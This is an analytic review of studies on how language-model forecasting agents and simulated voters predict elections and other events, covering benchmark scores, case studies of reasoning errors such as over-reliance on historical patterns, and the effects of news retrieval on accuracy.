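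*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation whose accuracy varied widely between presidential elections. Its average error for the very close 2022 election was 2.1 percentage points. But for 2017, it gave Moon Jae-in 71.3% of the vote when he had won 41.1%, and Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9% when he had won 21.4%. These errors show that the model was not simply reproducing the actual 2017 result. The simulation seems to have reduced a crowded race to a contest between two sides. That could reflect how commentators usually describe politics, but the voter profiles may also have contained too little information to identify Ahn's supporters.

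Since these elections had already happened, researchers need to know how much of the result a model remembers. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) includes a good test of this. It simulated voters in the 2021 Czech election, but also asked the models directly about the result and measured the accuracy of their answers. This test can show that a model remembers the result, but it can't show whether the simulated votes came from polls or from common opinions about each party.

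### Simulated voters in November 2026

The polling company Verasight simulated 14 Senate races before they took place, so the results could not have been in the model's training data. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes how the company created 1,000 voter profiles for each state and asked GPT-6 Sol how likely each person was to vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

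| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Without the average lean, it would be about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls (the square root of the squared error minus the squared lean). Much of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from leaning further toward Republicans on average.

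The profiles may have contributed to this lean. The researchers had adjusted them to match the 2024 election, which Trump won, but the midterm pattern suggests a swing away from his party. The simulation did worst among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose choices are hard to infer from that election. But the researchers also used 2026 figures for party identification, and the real polls leaned the same way, so the profiles can't fully explain the lean.

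Verasight sells surveys and has an interest in showing that real respondents are better. Still, fixing the forecasts in advance made the test much fairer than simulating a past election. It ruled out memorized results, but GPT-6 Sol may have seen earlier polls of the same races in training. The researchers didn't test whether sayings affected the answers.

### The midterms with and without the polls

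In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the political commentator Wheeler (2026) describes an informal test that came closer to separating the effect of polls from other influences. Two weeks before the midterms, he told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecast, then pick the winner of each chamber. All ten picked Democrats for both the House and the Senate. When he took that material away, six said Republicans would keep the Senate.

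The supplied material therefore seems to have changed several Senate picks, but the test can't show what the six relied on without it. They might have repeated a saying, remembered old polls, or reasoned from the seats at stake, since Democrats needed a net gain of four and most of their targets were in states that Trump had won. Political scientists who published forecasts before the election reached a similar view. According to *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026), all of them expected Democrats to take the House, but most expected a narrow Republican win in the Senate.

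Asking for a single pick also exaggerates small changes. A chatbot that raises the Democrats' chances from 45% to 55% switches its pick, even though its forecast has moved only 10 points. The Senate was close enough for this to matter. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied that Democrats had, on average, a 52% chance between late May and Election Day.

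By the end, Polymarket gave Democrats a 76% chance in the Senate and 94.5% in the House. FiftyPlusOne, the statistical forecast that Morris runs, gave them 79% and 98%. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found markets did no better than such forecasts for most of the campaign but did better close to Election Day.

The company Good Judgment employs "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat Mary Peltola won an undecided race in Alaska. The races are not independent tests, because Democrats did well nationally and anyone slightly more optimistic about them would have scored better in many states at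 once.

No published study appears to give language models' probabilities for the same races on the same dates, so it is unknown whether models beat these forecasters. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* shows chatbots favoring the Republican Dan Sullivan by 12 points in Alaska, where polls had Peltola slightly ahead. But the chatbots were telling undecided voters which candidate best matched their priorities, not predicting who would win.

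### Adding a saying to the same polls

None of these studies isolates the effect of a saying, which would require giving a model the same polls and prices in every prompt and adding the saying to only half of the prompts. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built a tool that could do this. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the midterms using fixed search results, while Hagar changed only a stored note about the user. A note saying that the user preferred a certain publisher made the models 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to include that publisher among their first three sources.

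Hagar measured which sources the models cited, not what they predicted, but the same method would work for forecasts. The midterm record is real evidence, so a model that didn't know it should change its forecast after learning it. A better test would use an invented precedent with no bearing on the race, such as "no candidate born in March has ever won this seat." If a model gives a candidate born in March a 60% chance based on the polls, it should still give 60% after reading that.

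## Agents that hold to a historical pattern after it has broken

The agent that underestimated turnout in New York was tested in Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which the company FutureSearch built to compare forecasting agents. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) also used BTF-2 to study how the agents reason. They found that some of the worst forecasts relied on a historical pattern after the conditions behind it had changed. This error is the opposite of preferring a good story to a frequency.

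### Forecasting from a frozen copy of the web

BTF-2 has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025, mostly in politics, regulation and economics. It uses *pastcasting*, which means forecasting events that have already been decided, with only information published beforehand. FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question, and the agents could search only those pages.

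Liptay and colleagues compared four models whose training ended before October 2025, because a later model's training data might include the outcomes. When they tried a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, it seemed to use information from after the questions were written.

The researchers recorded every search, page read and step of reasoning, so a reviewer can check whether an agent missed a fact or found it but gave it too little weight. The agents received a short prompt with no advice on how to forecast.

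| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. The columns are related by a simple formula, in which b is the share of events that happened:

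Brier score ≈ calibration error − refinement + b(1 − b)

FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of the answers in BTF-2 were "yes". The last term is therefore 0.198, which is also the score a forecaster would get by predicting 27.3% every time. All four agents scored clearly better than that, so they were using the facts of each case to some extent.

Grok was the best calibrated but the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who always gives London's average chance of rain. The comparison is exaggerated, because that meteorologist's refinement would be zero, while Grok's was 0.039.

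### How the reviewers chose the failures

Experienced human forecasters reviewed 130 forecasts by the Opus agent, the most accurate of the four. About half were its worst-scoring forecasts. The rest were those that did worst compared with a stronger forecaster, which FutureSearch had built from several agent runs and a set of corrections. On the 1,367 questions that both answered, the stronger forecaster scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130. FutureSearch sells access to the stronger forecaster, so the company has an interest in showing its advantages.

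The reviewers judged most of the 130 forecasts to be high quality, even though they had turned out badly. They found significant reasoning errors in 24. An error counted only if it recurred when the researchers ran the agent a second time.

The comparison with a stronger forecaster is meant to guard against hindsight. After a surprise, a reviewer can nearly always find some clue that pointed to it. If another forecaster gave a much better probability using only pages published beforehand, the clue was probably usable at the time.

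This is a sensible precaution, but the researchers still needed the outcomes to decide which forecasts had done badly. Suppose two equally good forecasters disagree about 100 questions. Each will be closer to the truth on about 50, and anyone who reviews only the second forecaster's 50 wins will think that forecaster is better. FutureSearch's stronger forecaster is better on average, but only by 0.011, so luck probably explains some of its biggest wins.

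Getting the same wrong forecast on a second run doesn't rule out bad luck either. In a separate test, Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these may be reasoning errors, but an agent that correctly gives an event a 20% chance on every run will also be on the wrong side every time if the event happens.

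For the same reason, a result in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) is less alarming than it sounds. Agents built on eight leading models did worse, on average, than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of its questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said either 25% or 75% would also do worse than the constant forecast on about a quarter of questions.

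### The kinds of error they found

Liptay and colleagues sort the errors into five types:

- The agent considers the most extreme version of an event, explains why it is unlikely, and gives too low a probability to milder versions that would also count.
- It extrapolates too strictly from a base rate after something has disrupted the process that produced it.
- It analyzes the question well, then falls back on a more cautious prior (its starting estimate).
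- It misjudges whether political or business leaders will do what they say.
- It fails to understand what those leaders have to gain or lose.

A question about Venezuela shows the first type. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* reports that the agent gave a 15% chance of an American drone strike or airstrike there by the end of 2025. Much of its reasoning was about air defenses and whether there were enough troops for an invasion. In December, the CIA hit an empty Venezuelan dock with a drone.

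Falling back on a cautious prior is harder to classify. FutureSearch describes rare cases in which the agent found the right answer and cited the correct precedent, then gave a probability that contradicted its analysis. In those cases, the agent should have followed the precedent more closely.

Liptay and colleagues don't say how many of the 24 errors belong to each type, so it is unclear how common the base-rate error was even among these failures. The types also overlap. The researchers present the Nigerian and Brazilian cases below as failures to understand leaders, but historical patterns contributed to both forecasts.

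### Sanctions on Iran

The Council of the European Union amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. The agent had to forecast whether the Council would amend them again between 15 October and 31 December. It put the probability at 95% in both runs, according to FutureSearch, but the next amendment came in March 2026.

The amendments had been frequent, but four dates are too few to justify 95%. The three gaps between them were two to three months each, and the end of December was about three months after the last amendment. Laplace's rule of succession gives an 80% chance that the fourth gap would be no longer than that. If the amendments had come at random times at the same average rate, the chance of at least one in the window would be about 65%. Unless the agent had a longer record to draw on, it would have been overconfident even if nothing had changed.

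The reason for the amendments had changed. The year's earlier amendments had been leading up to a mid-October deadline, and the September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to meet it. After that, the Council had little reason to act again before the new year. If this evidence was four times as likely before a pause as before another amendment, it would have lowered the forecast from 80% to 50%.

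The agent had found the evidence for a pause, writing that the package might reduce "the immediate need for further action", but it dismissed a pause because it "contradicts established patterns". This reasoning is circular, because the question was whether the pattern would continue. Here, the explanation of why the Council had been acting was a better guide than how often it had acted.

### The Argentine peso

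Another question was whether the peso's official exchange rate would fall by at least 8% between 15 October and 31 December. When the agent answered, the peso had already moved 6.5% in five days. The agent gave an 85% chance, but by the end of the year the rate had fallen only about 5%.

Here the agent extended one short trend, as models did with the epidemics and stock returns in controlled tests. It didn't really have a base rate. A suitable one would be how often currencies that have just fallen this quickly are still down by a similar amount ten weeks later.

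The peso was still 1.5 points short of the threshold, so if it had been equally likely to rise or fall from there, the chance of ending the year past the threshold would have been below 50%. Argentina's inflation was a reason to expect the peso to fall somewhat further, but an 85% probability required much more confidence that the panic would last.

The most important feature of the case was a midterm election six days away, in which the governing party was ahead. The party did well, and the peso rose roughly 10% the next day. The agent had mentioned the election in one line of its explanation.

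There is reason to doubt the 85% because the election could have moved the peso sharply in either direction, which made the previous five days a poor guide. FutureSearch gives a weaker reason, that a positive election result strengthens the currency by standard emerging-markets logic. That is also a narrative rule of thumb unless someone has counted how often it holds. Traders also knew who was leading, so the price may already have reflected part of the expected benefit.

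FutureSearch's account gives no forecast from the stronger forecaster for the peso or the Iran sanctions, so hindsight is harder to rule out in these two cases than in the next two.

### A strike in Nigeria

On 13 October 2025, the Academic Staff Union of Universities (ASUU) began a two-week warning strike across Nigeria. The question was whether it would begin another nationwide strike between 15 October and 31 December that lasted at least a week. The Opus agent gave this a 72% chance, and 75% in the second run, while the stronger forecaster gave it 30%. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and did not begin another. In December it signed an agreement with the government that included a 40% pay rise.

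The agent wrote that in most recent cycles, a warning strike had led to an indefinite one, though it gave no count. It also emphasized a warning from Chris Piwuna, the union's leader, that there would be "no going back" once the next phase began. Both supported the same prediction, so the agent's explanation can't show how much each contributed. Running the agent again without the quotation, and then without the strike history, would give a better idea.

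Liptay and colleagues attribute the agent's error to the rhetoric. They note that at the same press conference, Piwuna said the union would meet again "to decide when to begin" an indefinite strike, and that the agent left this out of its final reasoning. But the remark only weakly suggested that the union might not strike, because Piwuna said "when" and not "whether".

The state of the negotiations was a better reason for doubt. The two sides had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, which the agent mentioned but discounted.

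The stronger forecaster also used history, noting that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike and that universities close for Christmas. These patterns were more useful because they concerned the time available. The union in fact gave the government a month from 22 October, which left less than six weeks, including Christmas, for a strike to begin and last a week. The agent erred partly because it chose a less useful pattern, as with New York turnout.

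### Brazil's circular-economy bill

The fourth question was whether, by the end of 2025, Brazil's lower house would pass a bill to promote a circular economy, in which industry reuses and recycles materials. The bill had been on the agenda repeatedly that year, but every session had ended without a vote on it. The agent gave passage a 30% chance, and the stronger forecaster gave it 70%. The house passed the bill on 29 October.

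The bill's past failures are weaker evidence against its passage than they seem, because it needed to pass only once. Suppose it had come up at ten more sessions, with a 10% chance of passing at each. If the sessions were independent, its chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Real sessions aren't independent, since whatever blocks a bill one week may well block it the next, but the agent still needed a frequency for the whole period rather than for a single session.

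The agent read that industry opposed the bill, which industry representatives called a "legislative monster". It gave this considerable weight, although it had also read that the government, the opposition and industry later reached an agreement.

The agent overlooked the deadline set by COP30, the United Nations climate summit that Brazil was about to host. An environmental group in Congress had listed the bill as a priority for the summit, but none of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate.

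The second run found the connection but still forecast only 35%. If both runs would otherwise have forecast 30%, the second gave the summit little weight, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.26. Moving from 30% to the stronger forecaster's 70% would take a ratio of 5.4. Because the first run never found the relevant fact, only the second clearly shows an agent favoring a historical pattern over a case feature it knew about.

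FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* describes a similar forecast about American road-safety grants. The agent gave a 25% chance that the government would announce the grants by the end of 2025, because the administration had been processing such grants at about a tenth of its predecessor's speed. The government announced $982 million in grants on 23 December. FutureSearch suggests that officials had a motive to save the grants for one large announcement. That is plausible, but FutureSearch offered this explanation after the event, and the article gives no earlier forecast to support it.

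### What the stronger forecaster emphasized

If agents generally relied too much on history, we might expect a better forecaster to mention it less. Liptay and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each forecaster's explanations and rank ten features by prominence. The features come from CHAMPS KNOW, a set of principles developed in the Good Judgment Project. The table shows how often each of four features ranked in the top three.

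| Feature | Stronger forecaster | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Pre-mortems and post-mortems | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Search for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

Reference classes were slightly more prominent in the stronger forecaster's explanations than in the Opus agent's. The difference was much larger for pre-mortems, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast turned out wrong and asks why. A pre-mortem seems well suited to the Iran case because it would lead the agent to ask what could make the Council stop.

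But the researchers warn that the stronger forecaster had to write its explanations in a set format, while the other agents could choose their own. FutureSearch says its explanations include the strongest arguments on each side and the key uncertainties. A forecaster that has to include uncertainties will discuss what could go wrong more, whether or not that discussion changes the probability.

The ranking method also exaggerates the differences. Only three features can be in each explanation's top three, so one can rise only if another falls. The search for information was 56 percentage points lower for the stronger forecaster than for the Opus agent, so the other nine features had to be 56 points higher in total. The reviewers thought the comparison was unrealistic for this feature and left it out of their main chart, but it still affects the other percentages.

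Averaging could also explain part of the stronger forecaster's accuracy more simply. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* reports that averaging two Opus runs with one run each of Gemini and GPT-5.4 improved the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.125. That improvement is nearly half of the stronger forecaster's advantage, and it required no change in how the agents reasoned. Averaging removes errors that differ from run to run, but it can't correct an error that every run makes. The two Iran forecasts average 95%, and the two Brazil forecasts average 32.5%.

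### Newer agents on BTF-3

The Opus 4.6 cases may not apply to newer models. FutureSearch's next benchmark, BTF-3, has 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numerical ones, all written in late April and May 2026. FutureSearch (2026) reports Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5, 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. FutureSearch's own combined forecaster scored 0.112. These scores can't be compared directly with those on BTF-2 because the questions are different.

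Opus 5's training ended in May 2026, so its training data might have included some outcomes. FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and it got all five wrong. Its lead over the other agents was also no larger on questions closer to its training period. FutureSearch found no sign that it had learned the answers in training, though the more recent news in its training data may still have helped it search.

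FutureSearch also found that on most of the questions where Opus 5 did much better than the other agents, it had correctly doubted that something would happen by a deadline. The other agents must have given these events higher probabilities. They may have trusted announcements too much, or given too little weight to how often plans are delayed. Either mistake would be closer to base-rate neglect than to relying too much on history.

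FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* looks for errors by checking whether an agent's forecasts fit together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria. Each forecast looks possible alone, so you can see the mistake only by comparing the forecast for Austria with the one for the whole class of countries.

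Nine agents forecast the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions, and a reviewing model then adjusted forecasts that were inconsistent with one another. It changed Opus 5's forecasts the least, by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and Claude Sonnet 5's the most, by 2.04 points. Opus 5 was also the most accurate agent, and Claude Sonnet 5 the least. The adjustments improved all nine Brier scores, but by 0.003 at most, and only four of the improvements were statistically significant.

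This method might miss the error in the Iran case, because an agent that always expects patterns to continue would make forecasts that are consistent but wrong. FutureSearch argues that this is unlikely, since reasonable forecasts would all have to be wrong in a coordinated way, but always expecting patterns to continue would coordinate the errors. FutureSearch doesn't seem to have published a review of reasoning errors on BTF-3 like the one of 130 forecasts on BTF-2, so it is unclear whether newer agents extrapolate less.

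### Whether the opposite error is rarer

Dan Schwarz, who wrote FutureSearch's account of the Iran and peso forecasts, says he has seen agents rely too much on history more often than too little. This is his impression from looking through failures, and he gives no count of either error.

The other failures that FutureSearch has published make this impression harder to accept. Its *AI takes people at their word* describes a question asked after Donald Trump ordered an end to diplomatic outreach to Venezuela. The agent gave a 10% chance that his government or Nicolás Maduro's would confirm direct contact by the end of 2025. The two leaders spoke by phone in November and confirmed it. The agent had cited Trump's history of sudden reversals, but it gave that history too little weight and relied on the announcement.

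The agent also gave only a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct negotiations, after Lebanon's parliamentary speaker said an American initiative had collapsed. Officials from the two countries met in December. FutureSearch reports that the agent gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr in the last quarter of 2025. It had focused on the breakdown in diplomacy, but inspectors had been visiting such sites since late August. The agent would have made a much better forecast by assuming the visits would continue, though it may not have been able to find out about them.

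There are about as many of these cases as there are cases in which the agent relied too much on history. FutureSearch chose the cases to illustrate particular mistakes, so the counts don't show that the two errors are equally common. Whether a forecast relied too much on history can also depend on how a reviewer describes it, as the Nigerian strike shows.

The larger problem is that the reviewers left out the other 1,287 questions, many of which the agent may have answered well by expecting a pattern to continue. FutureSearch found in earlier work that what large institutions announce almost never happens within three months. An agent that applied this rule would have been wrong about some of the exceptions, but a review of its worst forecasts would include only those.

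Suppose a pattern continues in 90 of 100 comparable cases, and an agent gives it a 90% chance each time. Ten forecasts will be badly wrong, and a reviewer who reads only those could conclude that the agent relies too much on history. But lowering every forecast to 70% would worsen the agent's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. The agent would do better only if it could tell in advance which patterns were likely to break, as it perhaps could have with the sanctions on Iran.

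## What reading the news does to a forecast

In the Iran and Brazil cases, an agent discounted fresh evidence in favor of a pattern. Models may also make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to what they have just read. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested this by having four models answer 150 yes-or-no questions twice, once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets.

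The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions, from forecasting sites and prediction markets, covered January to July 2025, after the models' training had ended. The snippets had to predate the question. Each of six categories had 25 questions, so the four models together gave 100 answers per category.

| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
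| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| All (out of 600) | 382 | 373 |

Adding news barely changed the overall result, but it seemed to help with forecasts about finance and sports and to hurt with those about entertainment and technology.

With 25 questions per category, each question accounts for four percentage points of a model's accuracy. If the snippets lead a model to change nine of its 25 answers, and each change is as likely to create a mistake as to fix one, its score will typically rise or fall by three questions, or 12 points, even though the news has no effect on accuracy on average. The four models also forecast the same events from the same snippets, so their results are not four independent tests. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% on entertainment is harder to attribute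 to chance, but it is the largest of 24 such comparisons.

The study's Brier scores are unreliable, at least for GPT-4.1. Without news, that model got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model's probability is on the same side of 50% as its answer, a right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. The highest possible average at 88% accuracy is therefore 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1, or 0.34, which is below the reported 0.40.

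The prompt probably caused this. Models had to answer "yes" or "no" and give a confidence between 0 and 1, but the prompt didn't specify whether confidence meant the chance of "yes" or the chance that the answer was right. The paper's examples use both meanings. One lists "NO, 0.34", where 34% is the chance of "yes", and another lists a "no" with 0.85, where 85% is the chance of "no". Mixing them up can make a good forecast score badly. A correct "no" with 0.85 scores 0.02 if 85% is read as the chance of "no", but 0.72 if it is read as the chance of "yes". The counts in the table don't depend on the confidence figures.

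### Two headlines that seemed to mislead

Karkar and Chopra illustrate recency bias, or giving recent news too much weight, with a question from 11 June 2025 about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model gave this a 34% chance. With news of record highs and strategists' raised targets, its forecast rose to 54%. The index finished below 6,050.

But the headlines also included the approximate level of the index. Without that information, the model had given a 10% chance if the index stood at 5,800, 25–40% if it stood just below 6,000, and 50–65% if it had already reached 6,000. The news put the index near 6,000, so by the model's own reasoning, that level could justify 54% without any story about record highs.

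The model's more serious mistake was to make up a frequency. With the news, it wrote "Base rate" and then put the chance of a 0.8% rise over two days at 45–55%, without counting any past cases. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, which is about average for this index, the chance of such a rise is about 28%. Without the news, the model had overestimated similarly for an index at 6,000. That forecast was better partly because the model had no information on how high the index was.

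Both versions include the traders' sayings that 6,000 is a psychological barrier, that prices fall back after a run-up, and that momentum can carry prices higher. Some of these sayings support a higher forecast and others a lower one, and the model cited them before it read any news, so they don't explain why the forecast rose.

In the other example, which concerns rumors, the question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. According to the main text, the model first said "no" with 85% confidence, then read headlines suggesting that a rise to 150% was likely and switched to "yes" with 65%. But in the appendix transcript, the model raises the chance of "yes" from 12% to 42% and still answers "no", which was correct. The main text also attributes the switch to headlines from late April and May, although the question dates from 11 April and the study's rules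 excluded later news.

Much of the rise from 12% to 42% was probably reasonable. Without news, the model had no information about that month's tariff increases, and it rated a broad tariff above 150% as extremely unlikely in peacetime. The snippets reported rates of up to 145%, which is close to 150%. The rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.3, which doesn't seem excessive for that news. Evidence can favor an event that then doesn't happen, so a forecast that moves the wrong way isn't necessarily a mistake.

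Another failure in the study came from a shared acronym rather than from rumors or recent trends. The model was asked whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March, but it read snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered about the show instead.

### Newer models usually gain from searching

*Retrieval* means giving a model documents found by search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* tested it on newer models, with 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. The agents chose their own searches, in a news archive, on the web or in both, and a filter removed pages with information from after that date.

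Retrieval improved the Brier scores of all eight models in every setting. With both sources, GPT-6 Astra improved from 0.209 to 0.173 and Kimi K3 from 0.236 to 0.183. Models that read more pages tended to gain more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one full page per question and gained relatively little.

The researchers also compared results question by question, counting a question as a failure if the models did worse on it on average than a constant 50% forecast. Without retrieval, there were 117 failures. Retrieval corrected 41 of them, and some of the remaining 76 are presumably bad luck. Retrieval also misled the models on 11 of the 170 questions they had handled well without it.

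In one case, search corrected the kind of error that skewed the Iran forecast. The question was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of holds and gave another hold a 60–83% chance. With search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and rising inflation. Every model lowered its estimate of that chance to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate.

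*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) also found that search helps on average. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, at five points in each market's life. Search improved every model's overall score and worsened forecasts in only 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. But it hurt seven of the ten models on politics. GPT-5.2's squared error on political markets was about equal to the market's without search and 48% higher with it.

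The studies disagree about which subjects models forecast better after reading the news. News seemed to hurt technology forecasts in Karkar and Chopra's study, and search hurt six of ten models on science and technology in Lee and colleagues'. In the July 2026 questions, however, retrieval improved technology forecasts more than those on any other subject. Each of these results is based on 25 to 30 events.

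In finance, examples of failure are a poor guide to the average effect of news. Finance accounted for 7 of the 11 questions on which retrieval misled the models in July 2026, yet retrieval improved their finance forecasts on average. All four models that Karkar and Chopra tested also got more finance questions right with news, although the S&P 500 example presumably comes from that category.

Some of the benefit of search could come from finding other people's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) measured this with questions from prediction markets. A model without search scored 0.116. Giving it only the market price improved this to 0.103, and letting it search instead improved it to 0.085, so the price alone provided about 42% of the benefit of searching. A model with both scored 0.075, so the searches seem to have found useful information beyond the price. The July 2026 agents couldn't visit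 prediction-market sites, though news articles may have mentioned odds.

### When any coverage makes an event seem likely

The clearest case of news leading to base-rate neglect comes from a small model. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 questions about events, only 15% of which happened. Without news, its average forecast was 33%, already too high. With news, the average rose to 49%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Forecasting 15% for every question would have scored 0.127.

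News made the model's forecasts worse mainly by raising the probabilities it gave to nearly every event. The forecasts were too high by an average of 18 percentage points without news and 34 points with it. A Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so this bias added 0.032 to the score without news and 0.116 with it. The difference of 0.084 accounts for about nine-tenths of the deterioration in the score. The news did contain useful information, since the model became slightly better at telling which events were more likely.

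Journalists write about a possible event because someone thinks it might happen, so an article is weak evidence that the event will happen. The model seems to have treated almost any relevant article as strong evidence. Its average forecast was 20% when it had no articles and 46% when it had three to five, although events with more coverage may also have been somewhat more likely. Stressing base rates in the prompt and filtering the articles more strictly brought the score to 0.184, which was still worse than the score without articles.

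Larger models may also have this habit, and the July 2026 questions could have hidden it. Because 62% of those questions resolved "yes", an agent that raised its forecasts after reading anything would often have improved its score. But the same researchers had earlier tested three larger models on 300 Polymarket questions, only 22% of which resolved "yes". Searching the news archive improved all three scores, so if these models had the habit, it wasn't strong enough to cancel the benefit of reading. On another early set of 232 questions, though, the archive helped only one of three models.

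### Rumors, shared forecasts and the wrong coin

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes three ways agents misused what they read. The researchers traced eight questions in detail but didn't count how often each error occurred.

The first is trusting an unofficial report over a newer official one. The question was whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September. Every model gave this a 40% chance or less with only the news archive, but four gave it 50–75% with web search instead. Two of these four cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, even though the head of the program had more recently said the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. G1 did not launch by the deadline. This is better evidence of trusting rumors than the China tariff case, because the agents had a more reliable source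 and gave it less weight.

Models discount hearsay somewhat. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models about everyday situations and then added one sentence of evidence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The first wording moved the probability in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The second moved it 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of 15 model configurations, so an anonymous report kept most of its influence. Jhang doesn't claim that this is too much, because nobody knows how large the update should be in these situations. For the small models Lu and Zhang tested, labeling the same articles as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site made almost no difference to the forecast.

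It is also unclear whether models generally overreact to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models' revisions after a news item with those of human forecasters on Metaculus. According to Jhang, the paper concluded that the models tended to revise too little, though it didn't directly compare the size of the models' revisions with people's.

The second error is following a consensus that turns out to be wrong. The agents forecast whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. They found that the film industry expected well over that amount, and they put the probability at 72–99%. The film opened at $43.1 million, below every published forecast. Some agents had found more pessimistic predictions but treated them as a remote risk.

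No published forecast came close to the actual result, so it would be unfair to blame an agent for failing to predict it. But a 99% forecast is much more confident than a 72% one, and implies that results this far below expectations happen at most once in a hundred comparable films. An agent could have checked this by counting how often openings fall short of industry forecasts, and by how much. It couldn't have learned this from the agreement among the forecasts, because the forecasters could all have relied on the same information.

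Search didn't create this error either, since the models were at least 72% confident in every setting, including the one without search. Reading the industry's forecasts didn't correct the error.

The third error is applying a fact to the wrong case. The question was whether the US Mint would release any coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The agents read that a gold coin would take months to produce, and every model lowered its forecast. The Mint then released a $1 coin on a faster, unannounced schedule. The agents couldn't have known about that schedule, but they could have noticed that any Trump coin would count, so the wait for the gold coin didn't rule out another coin by the deadline.

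### Asking for the forecast as a story

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models the same news but varied how they had to answer. Twelve models forecast 334 Metaculus questions, using up to 30 article summaries per question. In one version, models gave a probability directly. In the other, they wrote a film script, set after the event, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and what probability they had given it.

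| Model | Direct forecast | Forecast in a script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The script gave worse Brier scores for 11 of the 12 models, all except Qwen3-235B. On a separate set of 130 questions, it gave worse scores for 10 of the 12.

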